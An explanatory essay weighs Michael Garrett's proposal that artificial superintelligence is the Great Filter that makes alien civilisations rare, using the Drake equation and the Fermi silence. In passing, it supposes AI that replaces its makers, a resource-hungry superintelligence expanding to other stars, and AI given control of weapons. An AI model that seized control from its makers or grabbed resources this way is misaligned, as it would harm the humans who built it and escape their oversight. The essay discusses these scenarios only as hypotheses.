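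Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that the filter is artificial superintelligence. He suggests that it arrives before a civilisation can establish itself securely on several planets, so a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years.

He applies this to the Drake equation, a way of estimating how many civilisations in the galaxy people could detect now. In its simplest form, the number is

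N = B × L

where B is the rate at which detectable civilisations appear and L is how long each remains detectable. If one appeared every ten years and lasted a million years, the galaxy would contain 100,000 of them. If each lasted 200 years, there would be 20, scattered among more than 100 billion stars, and astronomers could easily have missed them all.

The silence is therefore as compatible with a galaxy in which almost nothing evolves to build a radio as it is with Garrett's proposal. The figure of 200 years comes from assuming that AI is the filter, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. To explain the silence, a filter would also have to stop nearly every civilisation. If a million had arisen and AI had destroyed 99% of them, 10,000 would have been left to spread.

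The main objection is that AI that replaced its makers could spread and be seen. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) notes that we see no civilisation spanning several star systems. AI would be well suited to build one, since it could survive journeys that would kill living travellers. Centauri Dreams also reports that many people expect any alien intelligence humanity meets to be a machine, and that AI components might travel on humanity's own first interstellar probes. The resource-hungry superintelligence that MIRI fears would have a strong reason to travel to other stars and use their resources too. If many civilisations had ended that way, their machines should be widespread and visible.

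Garrett's idea survives this objection if AI usually doesn't outlast the civilisation that built it. A civilisation might put AI in charge of weapons and destroy itself in a nuclear war, along with the power stations and data centres the AI needs. The people who maintained the AI might also die out before it could maintain itself. Machines that didn't try to expand would be hard to see too, but this would have to be true of nearly every such system in the galaxy.

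Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations or their machines. This fits an AI catastrophe that leaves nobody in charge better than one that leaves machines in charge for millions of years. It is also some evidence against the idea that civilisations commonly fall to expanding AI. But if humanity is the first civilisation in its part of the universe to reach this point, we can't infer anything from the lack of signs about what will happen on Earth.
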